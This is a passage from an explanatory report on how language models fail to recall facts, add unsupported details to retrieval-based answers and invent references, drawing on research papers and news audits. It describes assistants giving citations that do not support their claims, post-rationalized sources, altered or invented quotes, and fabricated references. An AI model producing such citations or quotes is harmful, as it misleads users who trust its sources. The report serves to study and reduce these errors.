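| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

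Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 rarely lack a fact, so most of their failures are failures of recall. Recall failures can also become more common as models get larger. As the Gemma 3 models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of facts, but recall failures rose from 13% to 32%.

Rare facts were much harder to recall than popular ones. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones.

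Reversed questions were also harder. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, but both reversed questions for only 74%. In multiple choice, though, none of the 13 models did worse on reversed questions, and nine did better. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have learned the link in both directions but can't always recall it.

Another possible explanation is that when "Love and Money" is one of the options, the model starts from that name and checks whether Bobby Paterson was the band's bassist. It can then answer a reversed question using the fact in its original direction. The results show that the model can use the fact once it is given the right name, but not that it has stored a separate link from the bassist to the band. Users can apply this by asking the model to list several candidates and check each one.

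### Whether the encoding test proves that a fact is stored

The encoding questions include about 100 words of context on average. This context can help a model recall the fact, but it could also help the model guess. In the Love and Money example, the context includes the other members' names and where and when the band formed (Glasgow, 1985), so a model might guess a Glasgow bassist it associates with those members. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing facts that are hard to guess and switching thinking off. Testing the same models on pages written after their training would help show how often the context alone is enough to guess the answer.

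The standard for knowledge is also much stricter than the one for encoding, since a model must pass all four questions to count as knowing a fact but only one of two to count as having encoded it. This makes recall look worse than it would if someone asked a single question. GPT-5 passed all four questions for about 65% of the facts it had encoded. Together with its scores for each direction, this implies that it passed both wordings in at least one direction for about 92%. Many of its recall failures therefore involve facts it can give in one direction but not the other.

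A fact can pass the encoding test even if the model gets every paraphrase of the question wrong. The re-elicitation test would classify such an error as a confabulation, although the model could give the right answer from the surrounding text. To check for this, someone with the source article can turn search off, paste in the text up to the missing fact and ask the model to continue. A right answer suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model has stored the fact.

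Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in overall performance between the formal and natural wordings in any of 104 comparisons. This is compatible with the finding that some paraphrases work and others fail, because two wordings can have the same average while working for different facts. Trying several paraphrases is still a sensible test for a particular fact.

The biggest limitation is that all the facts come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training data. Other websites may also repeat many of these facts. The high encoding rates are therefore weak evidence about a company's internal documents, a local historian's career or a birthday that appeared once in the training data. For such facts, missing knowledge is still a likely explanation.

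### How thinking helps a model recall a fact

In the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but did not recall without it, and less than 20% of those they had not encoded. Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. For GPT-5, thinking reduced the gap between direct and reversed questions from nine points to two.

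It is surprising that thinking helps models answer these questions, because most need only one fact. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why it helps, using models whose thinking can be turned on or off. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured how often at least one was right. In some cases, thinking nearly doubled that rate. Questions labelled as needing several steps or reasoning didn't benefit more than simple ones, though there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

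Part of the benefit of thinking comes from extra computation. With its thinking replaced by "Let me think.", repeated to the same length as the original, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an accuracy of 26.2% on a checked version of SimpleQA, compared with 20.6% without thinking. On another set, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. A single "Let me think." helped less. On SimpleQA, results improved as the repeated text grew to about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

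The facts a model writes while thinking also help it recall answers. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts and removed any that repeated the question or revealed the right answer or the model's own answer. Giving the model the short list that remained, with thinking switched off, recovered most of the benefit of thinking. For a question about where Oasis first played, details about the band's early years in Manchester might similarly help the model recall the Boardwalk club.

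Reasoning models don't always use their thinking well to recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a "think step-by-step" instruction helped them answer factual questions, although they didn't need it for maths or coding. It also reports that reinforcement learning can improve their recall.

Asking a model to think may be less useful if it wasn't trained to do so. Calderon and colleagues found that prompting Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters to reason step by step made them more likely to answer correctly at least once, but less likely to do so consistently. Thinking mostly improved both measures for the models trained to do it. Other differences between the models could explain part of this contrast, but it is a good reason to check several answers before relying on such a prompt.

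### When thinking invents the intermediate steps

The model generates the facts in its thinking, so it can invent those too. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every one of these facts. When any of them was invented, the final answer was substantially more likely to be wrong. The facts in the thinking can lead the model towards a right or wrong answer, depending on whether they are true.

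The risk that reasoning produces a wrong answer is probably highest when the model hasn't stored the right one. Calderon and colleagues describe how a model that doesn't know where Oasis first played might still work it out. It could recall that the band formed in Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a famous club there and that new bands often played at it. The Boardwalk is the correct answer, but the same reasoning would give a wrong answer for a Manchester band that first played somewhere else.

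Even if the model gives the same answer every time, the user should look up the claims the answer depends on. In the Oasis example, the user needs a source for the claim that Oasis played their first show at the Boardwalk, not just for the claim that the Boardwalk was in Manchester.

Gekhman and colleagues also simulated a system that favours answers whose reasoning contains no invented facts, and found that this improved accuracy. In practice, this requires a reliable way to check the facts. If a system can check them by web search, it may be simpler to search for the answer directly.

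Thinking also takes more time and computation, and a gain in recall may come with the drop in abstention found in some reasoning models.

### Training and outside lookup

A developer who controls the training data should state each fact in both orders, for example "Daphne Barrington directed the film" and "The film's director is Daphne Barrington". In the experiment with invented celebrities, 30 paraphrases of a fact in one order did not help the model answer questions in the other order, even when the training data stated other facts in both orders.

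Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. With the same amount of computation, these models did far better than models with standard training on questions that reverse the order in which a fact was stated. Calderon and colleagues suggest also training on questions and answers that the model generates from the training texts. These methods are for developers. Fine-tuning a finished model on new facts can make it forget old ones.

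Most users can either have the model think before it answers or have it look the fact up. Thinking is worth trying if the fact is well documented and the model sometimes gets it right. A search is safer when an error would be serious or the fact is unlikely to be in the training data. Searching also helps with reversed questions, because a model can usually answer in either direction once the fact is in its input. But the search has to find the right document, and the model has to use it correctly.

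## Answers from retrieved documents that lack support

A model can add unsupported details even when its input includes retrieved documents. Diagnosis should start with the passages the search step returned, because search and reading failures need different fixes.

### Where invention enters

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe a fairly typical system that answers questions from Wikipedia.

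1. The software splits the articles into passages of 100 tokens.
2. A search step finds the 30 passages that best match the words of the question.
3. A second model ranks these passages, and the software keeps the best five.
4. The software places the five passages in the language model's input, together with the question.
5. The model writes an answer and marks which passages its statements come from.

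Suppose a visitor asks the clock museum's chatbot how long the renovation took. The museum's notice says eighteen months.

| What goes wrong | What the model receives | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| The search misses the notice | A page about the museum's history | "Two years", a typical figure |
| The passage is incomplete | The month when the renovation began, but not when it ended | "Two years", again a guess |
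| The passage is buried | The notice, among dozens of passages about other museums | The length of another museum's renovation |
| The model overrides the passage | The notice, clearly worded | "Two years", because its weights favour that figure |
| The model credits the wrong passage | The notice and a page of opening hours | "Eighteen months", with a link to the opening hours |

Better search can fix only the first two problems. Retrieving more text makes it more likely that the notice is included, but it also lengthens the input. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, cite earlier work on models that overlook information in the middle of long inputs. In their own tests, raising the limit from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens modestly increased the share of questions that the retrieved text could answer, but raising it further to 10,000 added almost nothing. A developer can run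 the same comparison before paying for longer inputs.

It is harder to prove that a model has overridden a passage, because the answer doesn't show why the model ignored it. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, contains two likely cases. In May 2025, Gemini wrote about Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. Both errors fit what the models' training text would have favoured.

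### Judging whether the passages are sufficient

A passage can be about the right subject and still not answer the question. Joren and colleagues therefore ask whether the retrieved text is sufficient, meaning that its information supports some plausible answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for "What country does Ali live in?", because Texas also has a Paris. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

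This definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a working system can apply it before replying. Text that gives a wrong answer can therefore also count as sufficient.

To test whether a model could judge if a retrieved text was sufficient to answer a question, people labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and texts. Many of the insufficient texts contained closely related information. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, agreed with the human labels on 93% of the pairs. Checking whether the text contained the reference answer matched the labels on 81%, but a live system can't do this because it has no reference answer.

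The researchers then used Gemini to label larger question sets. In FreshQA, which includes web pages chosen by people, 77.4% of the questions had sufficient context. In Musique, whose questions require combining several facts, the figure was only 44.6%, even though each question comes with 20 passages meant to support the answer. A model can therefore appear unreliable on a test set because many of the questions lack the necessary text.

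### What models do when the text falls short

The table shows how four models from 2024 answered the 115 human-labelled questions, as percentages of each group. The sufficient group has 63 questions and the insufficient group 52, so one question can shift a figure by about two points.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Wrong | Declined | Insufficient: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
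| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 9.6 | 40.4 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 12.7 | 4.8 | 23.1 | 15.4 | 61.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 3.2 | 11.1 | 9.6 | 36.5 | 53.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 25.4 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 34.6 | 55.8 |

Insufficient text made Claude give wrong answers about eleven times as often but hardly changed GPT-4o's rate. All four models declined more often than they guessed in this group. On the larger sets, Joren and colleagues found that models guessed more often than they declined when the text was insufficient, especially on questions that need several facts.

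All the models made errors even when the retrieved text was sufficient to answer the question. Some errors came from failing to combine facts or do arithmetic. Others occurred where the retrieved page disagreed with the reference answer, so the model may have read the page correctly.

Models also decline less often when they receive documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any added text may increase a model's confidence. Fewer refusals can also be appropriate, since retrieval is meant to provide missing facts. Gemini's 100% rate was on FreshQA, where the answers change over time, so declining was sensible until it received current pages.

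*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), by two of the paper's authors, reports that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without any text and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient text. But the first percentage seems to cover all the questions, and the second only those for which the search found too little, which may be harder. The full results for another small model, Mistral 7B, don't show such a rise. With retrieval, its share of wrong answers fell from 63.6% to 59.4% on Musique and from 60.4% to 44.2% on HotpotQA. On Musique it also declined to answer less often, but its share of right answers rose by more than its share of declined questions fell.

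Retrieval therefore doesn't always increase fabrication overall. The risk is greatest when a search returns a related document that doesn't contain the answer, such as the museum's history page.

Models also answered many questions correctly when the retrieved text was insufficient. On Musique, GPT-4o answered 61.4% of such questions correctly. Some correct answers were lucky guesses on yes/no questions, and in other cases the model added a fact from its weights. One question asked which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The retrieved text listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the model had to know the role already. If it cites the page about the film, it gives a correct answer with a real source that doesn't support it.

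### Correct citations and faithful citations

A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. Wallat and colleagues call it faithful if the document also helped to produce the statement. In their example, a model is given one document that says Berlin is the capital of Germany and another about Berlin's nightlife, and it answers that the capital is Berlin. Citing the first document is correct, unlike citing the second, but it's faithful only if the model used that document to answer. If the model answered from its weights and then looked for a document that mentioned Berlin, they call the citation post-rationalized.

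Some systems write the answer first and then run a separate search for sources, so those sources can't have influenced the answer.

A correct citation is enough for a reader who only wants to verify that Berlin is the capital. Faithfulness matters more to whoever maintains the system. If the museum corrects its notice, an answer based on the notice will change too, but an answer drawn from the model's weights will stay the same, and the model may keep citing the notice even though it now contradicts the answer.

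Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained for retrieval. They used real questions from Google searches.

1. The model answered each question with citations.
2. The researchers took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another document.
3. They asked the question again with the altered document in the input.
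4. If the model repeated the phrase, they checked whether it now cited the altered document for it.

A document that merely ends with "Emperor penguin" gives no evidence about the largest penguin, so a citation to it suggests that the model was matching words. When the researchers altered randomly chosen documents, the model cited them in 12% of cases (116 of 936). It cited altered documents more often if it had previously judged them relevant but not cited them (57%) or had cited them for something else (55%).

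The model cited 57% of the documents that had been altered to attract a citation. The abstract describes this figure as a share of citations, which makes the problem sound larger than the test shows, because ordinary documents don't have the answer pasted at the end. A relevant document about penguins might also partly support the answer after the change. The 12% is easier to interpret but may be too low, because Command R+ first filters out documents it classifies as irrelevant. Wallat and colleagues tested only one model and acknowledge that their evidence is limited.

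A developer can test whether a model's answer comes from a retrieved document by changing a fact in the document, for example from eighteen months to ten, and asking again. If the model still answers "eighteen months" and cites the document, the answer didn't come from the document. If it switches to ten, it is using the document. The test works best with a fact that the model could plausibly know or guess, since otherwise the document is the only likely source of the answer.

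### Audits of news and search assistants

The BBC/EBU audit is the largest of these tests. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They worked in 14 languages and rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the treatment of opinion.

The assistants' answers had at least one significant problem in 45% of cases. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy problems at 20%. The assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%, but differed greatly on sourcing. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate of sourcing problems would have been about 18%.

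These percentages include missing links and vague credits as well as unsupported citations, because the journalists counted all three as sourcing problems. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it used phrases such as "according to Radio France" with a link to someone else's page or no link. The test may have encouraged this, because every question came with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. BBC/EBU suggests that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster without finding its pages.

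Other answers more clearly credited sources with claims they did not contain. Perplexity claimed that the German news programme *Tagesschau* described Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the cited page did not say this. ChatGPT listed figures for Chinese exports, many of which appeared in neither of its two sources. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations" because they make an answer look well researched without supporting it. The PerplexityAI biographies in the FActScore study also showed that a link is weak evidence that a claim is supported.

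Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with them. In an answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted a union leader as saying that members could not withstand "drastic pay reductions". Her words in the cited article were "savage pay cuts", which has a similar meaning. Two other quotes in the same answer appeared to be invented.

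The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions added by individual broadcasters. BBC/EBU cites a similar trend in tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The share of questions that chatbots didn't answer fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, as the chatbots began to search the web. This is consistent with the lower refusal rates that Joren and colleagues found with retrieval, but the chatbots also changed in other ways during that year.

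The broadcasters have a stake in the result, since their report also calls for more control over how assistants use their content. But many of their examples compare an answer with a public page, so readers can check them. The questions covered several fast-moving stories, which caused more errors than simple factual questions.

Among answers to the BBC's own questions, the share with significant problems fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later. This suggests some improvement, but the comparison is rough because the two rounds used different questions and partly different products.

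In March 2025, the Tow Center at Columbia University published a test of eight AI search tools, which had to find the source of a quoted news passage (*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Columbia Journalism Review). The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they rarely indicated uncertainty. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, according to eWeek.

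These rates are not comparable with the 31% in the BBC/EBU audit, because finding the article behind a passage is a search task. A tool could fail at it and still summarise an article correctly once it has the text. The results are more relevant to someone who asks an assistant where a quote comes from.

There is little newer evidence. Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026) describes a Polish replication of the BBC/EBU audit that had similar results. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still cited the BBC/EBU figures from October 2025. In that audit, the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini ran on 2.5 Flash, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The kinds of error are more useful, because developers can check new systems for them.

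Users can't be relied on to catch these errors. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. A system whose citations must be accurate should therefore check them before the user sees the answer.

### Checking sufficiency before answering

The simplest safeguard is to have a second model judge whether the retrieved text is sufficient, and have the system decline to answer if it isn't. On Musique, however, this rule would have discarded the many right answers that GPT-4o gave from insufficient text. That loss may be acceptable in a legal or medical system, where users need a source that supports every answer.

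Joren and colleagues developed a less drastic method that combines the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. The system answers only if the combined score is above a chosen threshold. On HotpotQA, accuracy on the answered questions was higher than with the model's estimate alone, by more than 10% for Gemma at its most cautious settings and by more than 5% for Gemini when the system answered about 70% of the questions. The method didn't help Gemma on Musique.

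Training the model to decline worked much worse. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples, after changing the answer to "I don't know" in 400 whose text was insufficient to answer the question. On Musique, this training lowered the share of questions the model declined from 11.8% to 2.2% and raised its share of wrong answers from 59.4% to 74.8%. Training on the original answers alone reduced refusals to zero, so the "I don't know" examples had some effect, but far too little to offset the other examples, which taught the model to answer.

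A sufficiency check doesn't test whether the text is true or current. When asked about bird flu, Copilot reported that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. That article would pass the check for a question about such a trial, unless the check also considered its date. Including each passage's publication date, and the current date in the instructions, can help the model recognize outdated text. The check also doesn't prevent a model from misreading sufficient text.

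### Searching in several rounds

Sometimes the missing information is in the collection, but the question doesn't contain the words needed to find it. For example, an employee may ask for the specifications of the server used in a project, but the project documents may give only the server's ID number. The system then has to search again for that number.

Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*, describe a Google product that does this.

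1. One model breaks the question into parts and writes search queries for each.
2. The system retrieves passages and drafts an answer.
3. Another model compares the question, the draft and the passages, and lists what is missing.
4. The system writes new queries for the missing parts and searches again.
5. When the check finds the text sufficient, a model writes the final answer.

One test question was which of the two most-watched television finales ran longer, and by how much. A single search returned the viewing figures but no running times. After identifying the programmes as *M\*A\*S\*H* and *Cheers*, the system could search for the length of each finale.

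The system answered 90.1% of 824 such questions correctly, with 2,676 PDF files and three unrelated collections to choose from. Google reports that the system's accuracy on factual test sets was up to 34% higher than with standard retrieval. Google was testing its own product, and a language model graded the answers. The published figures don't separate wrong answers from refusals, so they don't show how often the system still invented something.

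More searching can't find information that nobody recorded. In another of Google's examples, a doctor asks whether a patient had any allergic reactions in hospital, and the system searches the notes again for words such as "rashes". The system needs a limit on the number of search rounds. If it still finds nothing, it should report that it found no mention of a reaction in the notes, not that the patient had none. In the BBC/EBU audit, Perplexity mistook missing information for a denial. It found nothing in a Georgian broadcaster's coverage about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

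### Checking quotes and individual sentences

A system can also have the model copy the relevant sentences from the passages before answering. A program then searches for each sentence in the original, as in the test for missing files, and the model answers only from sentences that match exactly. A program should do the matching because a reader could easily miss an altered quote, such as the change from "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" in the news audit.

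Exact matching can confirm that quoted words appear in a source, but not that the answer uses them correctly. For example, Copilot took a Czech politician's claim that NATO membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history and presented it as fact. An exact-match check would have found the words in the cited interview and missed the error. Quoting also works less well when the answer depends on many passages or on a calculation.

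A support check covers statements in the model's own words. A second model checks whether the cited passage implies each sentence in the answer, and the system removes or flags unsupported sentences. Joren and colleagues used a model trained for this kind of task to check whether retrieved text supported the reference answers. When it found support, people had judged the text sufficient in 94% of cases, but it found support in only 73% of the texts they had judged sufficient. Some of the misses may come from faulty reference answers. A strict check will still probably remove some supported sentences, and the automated claim checkers tested on web evidence had the same weakness.

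The check should also cover sentences without citations. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question about how long Gabby, a character in the novel *The Choice*, was in a coma. The response attached five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice", but none to "three months", which was the answer to the question. It could still score highly on a metric that counts only the share of correct citations.

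## Invented references

In the barley example, a model cited a nonexistent article by "Hartmann and Lee" to support a claim. Models produce such references easily because most of a reference follows regular patterns, but which author, title and journal belong together is a separate fact for each article.

### How the parts come together

Suppose the full reference was:

Hartmann, K., & Lee, S. (2014). Drought stress and grain protein in spring barley. *Journal of Cereal Science*, 59, 112–119.

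A language model can cite a made-up article in a real journal. It might also add a DOI, a string of characters that identifies one publication.

| Part | What patterns can supply | What the model must have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Surnames common in the field | Who wrote this article |
| Title | Words from the claim, in the usual style | The exact wording |
| Journal | A journal that publishes such work | Where this article appeared |
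| Year and volume | A likely year and the volume that goes with it | When this article appeared |
| Pages and DOI | A normal page range and the publisher's usual prefix | The exact numbers |

If the model has learned a real article well, the correct continuation after the authors' names is far more likely than any other. If it hasn't, the citation format still requires a year after the names, so the model writes a plausible one.

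An article's pairing with its journal, year and first author is an arbitrary fact, like a person's birthday, so a model that hasn't learned it can only guess. Suppose the model guesses the journal correctly half the time, the year one time in five and the first author one time in fifty. If the guesses are independent, all three are right only one time in 500, although each looks plausible.

### Three kinds of faulty reference

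Some invented references are to articles that don't exist, so the writer has to find another source or drop the claim. Others combine parts of real references, such as the title of one article and the DOI of another. A third kind refers to a real article but has errors in details such as the coauthors, which the writer can correct from a database.

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, measured how often each kind occurs. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. The table covers 24,518 responses. The third row is calculated from the published figures.

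| Result | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| No article with that title found | 55.4% |
| Real title, but no identifier that leads to the article | 12.0% |
| Real title and working identifier, but a wrong journal, year or author list | 16.0% |
| Correct in every field checked | 14.9% |
| Model declined | 1.7% |

The 26 models included small and old ones. The five released in 2026 did better, inventing 35.3% of references and getting 31.8% fully correct. For 50 of the passages, the removed reference was itself fabricated, so the models had no real reference to recover. The researchers counted any real article as a success and did not check whether it supported the passage.

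Among references with a real title and a working identifier, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the first author was usually correct and the coauthors were invented. This is likely because other texts often cite an article by its first author and "et al.", so the model has seen the title with that name far more often than with the coauthors' names.

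Some references with real titles had identifiers for unrelated papers. One model paired the exact title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease with the identifier of an orthodontics paper. References can also name the wrong people or journals. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* mentions an editorial in which at least nine of the 31 references were faulty. Some of the faulty ones credited real scholars with articles they didn't write. Claude 3.5 Haiku also credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper by other people.

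In practice the three kinds overlap, because an invented title may come with a real author and journal. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes Ansari's analysis of 100 faulty citations in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Ansari classed 66 as total fabrications, but all 100 had errors in several fields.

### Whether models can recognise their own inventions

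A model that has learned a real article should also be able to name its authors. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) used this idea to test six models, including GPT-4.

1. Each model listed five existing titles on each of 200 computer science topics.
2. The researchers searched the web for each exact title and counted it as invented if they found nothing. On a sample of 100, four experts agreed with this rule at least 99% of the time.
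3. They asked the same model, in three separate sessions, who wrote the work.
4. The model then estimated how much the three lists of authors overlapped. Little overlap suggested that the title was invented.

They also asked directly whether each work existed, ten times per title. GPT-4 had invented 46.8% of its titles. Asking it for each work's authors separated real titles from invented ones with a score of 0.878, where 0.5 is chance, and the best direct question scored 0.887. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, asking for authors worked better than asking directly. Neither method worked well on the smallest models.

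The test fails when an invented title resembles a real one. GPT-4 made up "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and, all three times it was asked who wrote it, named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The test also wrongly flags real works whose authors the model can't recall.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that changing how a model generates text could reduce invented references, perhaps without changing its training. This is reasonable for withholding doubtful titles, but a model that can detect that it invented a reference may not have a correct one to replace it. The experiment shows that these models often had a usable signal that a title was invented, much like the signals for unfamiliar names, but it doesn't show why they wrote the titles anyway.

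Many of the invented titles that Agrawal and colleagues examined looked like combinations of existing ones. Models seem to rarely copy known fakes, since Topaz and colleagues found that the references models invented hardly resembled the false ones printed in the same passages. The identifiers overlapped in only 0.1% of cases.

If references are hard because they contain arbitrary facts, the DOI should be especially hard. According to *MuninAI* (2026), Rao and Callison-Burch measured accuracy for each field across 931 papers and found that models consistently did worst on the DOI. This supports the explanation, but nobody has traced how a model computes an invented reference, the way Lindsey and colleagues did for questions about familiar names.

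### Two audits of published papers

These experiments show what models produce, but authors may catch some of the errors before publication. Two audits from May 2026 examined the errors that reach publication.

Topaz's group published the first as a letter in *The Lancet*. It covered papers in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. An automated system checked the papers' references against PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar (*Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature*, Practical Neurology, 2026). The system classed a reference as fabricated if it appeared in none of the four and was not filtered out as an ordinary mismatch.

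Fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Over the same period, the share of papers with at least one rose from 1 in 2,828 to 1 in 277. Most affected papers had only one or two, but Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* mentions a paper in which 18 of 30 references were fake.

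Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked references in a sample of PubMed Central papers and in three collections of preprints (papers posted before peer review): arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law). They searched for each cited title in large databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real titles go unmatched, for example because software misreads them, so the researchers measured how far the share of unmatched titles had risen above its level before ChatGPT.

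| | *The Lancet* audit | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.47 million, January 2023 to February 2026 | 2.5 million, from 2020 to 2025 |
| References | 97.1 million | 111 million |
| What counts | A single reference found in none of four databases | The rise in unmatched titles since ChatGPT |
| Result | 4,046 references in 2,810 papers | An estimated 146,932 references in 2025 |

By August 2025, the estimated share of invented references was 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. The annual total assumes that the trends up to August continued until the end of the year.

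### Why the totals differ so much

The preprint collections explain only part of the difference. For PubMed Central alone, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in August 2025, about twice as many as *The Lancet* audit found in more than three years. The audit's rate for late 2025 was 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers. At an average of 39 checked references per paper, that is about 1.3 per 10,000 references. The rate in Zhao and colleagues' study was 27 per 10,000, roughly twenty times as high.

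The rule for including references probably matters more. *The Lancet* audit checked only references with a PubMed identifier, a number PubMed assigns to each article it lists. An article that doesn't exist has no such number, so the audit could catch an invented reference only if it carried a wrong one. Topaz and colleagues describe the references flagged in that audit as invented titles and authors paired with identifiers of unrelated papers. The audit left out 23% of references, according to HealthDay's *audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), and invented references without an identifier were among them.

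The two methods also treat doubtful cases differently. The validation of *The Lancet* audit estimated how many flagged references were really fake, but not how many fakes the audit missed. Zhao and colleagues attribute every unexplained rise in unmatched titles to fabrication, so any other cause of such a rise after 2022 would inflate their estimate. They call it a likely lower bound because they allow for spelling differences and check only titles. They also accept a title as real if several papers cite it, even if no one can find the article. *The Lancet* total is almost certainly far too low, while the larger total from Zhao and colleagues is plausible but less certain than an exact six-digit figure implies.

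Neither audit proves that a model wrote any particular reference. *The Lancet* audit could not determine causes, and it lists deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers, as other possibilities. Zhao and colleagues estimate an excess across whole collections and don't label individual references as invented, but their evidence that language models are the main cause is fairly strong. The rate was stable until late 2022, and it is higher in fields and papers whose wording suggests more use of AI. However, the steepest rise began only in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the later spread of AI search and research assistants may explain the delay.

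### Court filings

Legal citations also follow a regular pattern of two party names, a court, a year and a page number. Agrawal and colleagues recount that in 2023 a US judge sanctioned two New York lawyers for a brief that cited several cases invented by ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues cite an April 2026 *New York Times* report that a leading law firm blamed AI "hallucinations" for errors in a court filing. A lawyer can use a legal database to check that each case exists, but also has to read the decision, because a real case may not support the argument.

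### Looking up a reference

For a single reference, a manual check takes a few minutes.

1. Search for the exact title in a general index, such as Google Scholar or Crossref, and in one for the field, such as PubMed.
2. Open the DOI and check that it leads to an article with the same title.
3. Replace the whole reference with the record from the database. If you correct only the field that looks wrong, invented coauthors may remain.
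4. Read the part of the article that should support the claim.

A Google Scholar entry that leads to no article doesn't show that a reference is real. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of titles that exist only as references in other papers, so an invented reference in one paper can make the same reference look real in another. A failed search doesn't prove that a reference is invented either, since the indexes may not include some books, reports and articles in smaller languages.

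### Searching before citing

A system can avoid most invented references by finding an article before citing it. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, checked 100 references from academic search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit. He reports that such tools almost never invent references, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. The remaining problems were small errors copied from the index and real papers that didn't support the claims they were cited for. A sample of 100 references is too small to measure a rare error precisely, but his explanation is convincing.

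Developers of other systems can use the same method. The model writes only a label for a retrieved article, and the software replaces the label with the full reference from the database, so the model cannot invent a coauthor or a DOI. Topaz and colleagues also recommend that retrieval supply the complete record.

A model without search can decline to give a reference, but few models do. In the test with 26 models, Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the requests, and only 10.2% of all its responses were invented references. However, 21.3% of the references it did give were invented, compared with 13.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never declined.

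### Automated checkers

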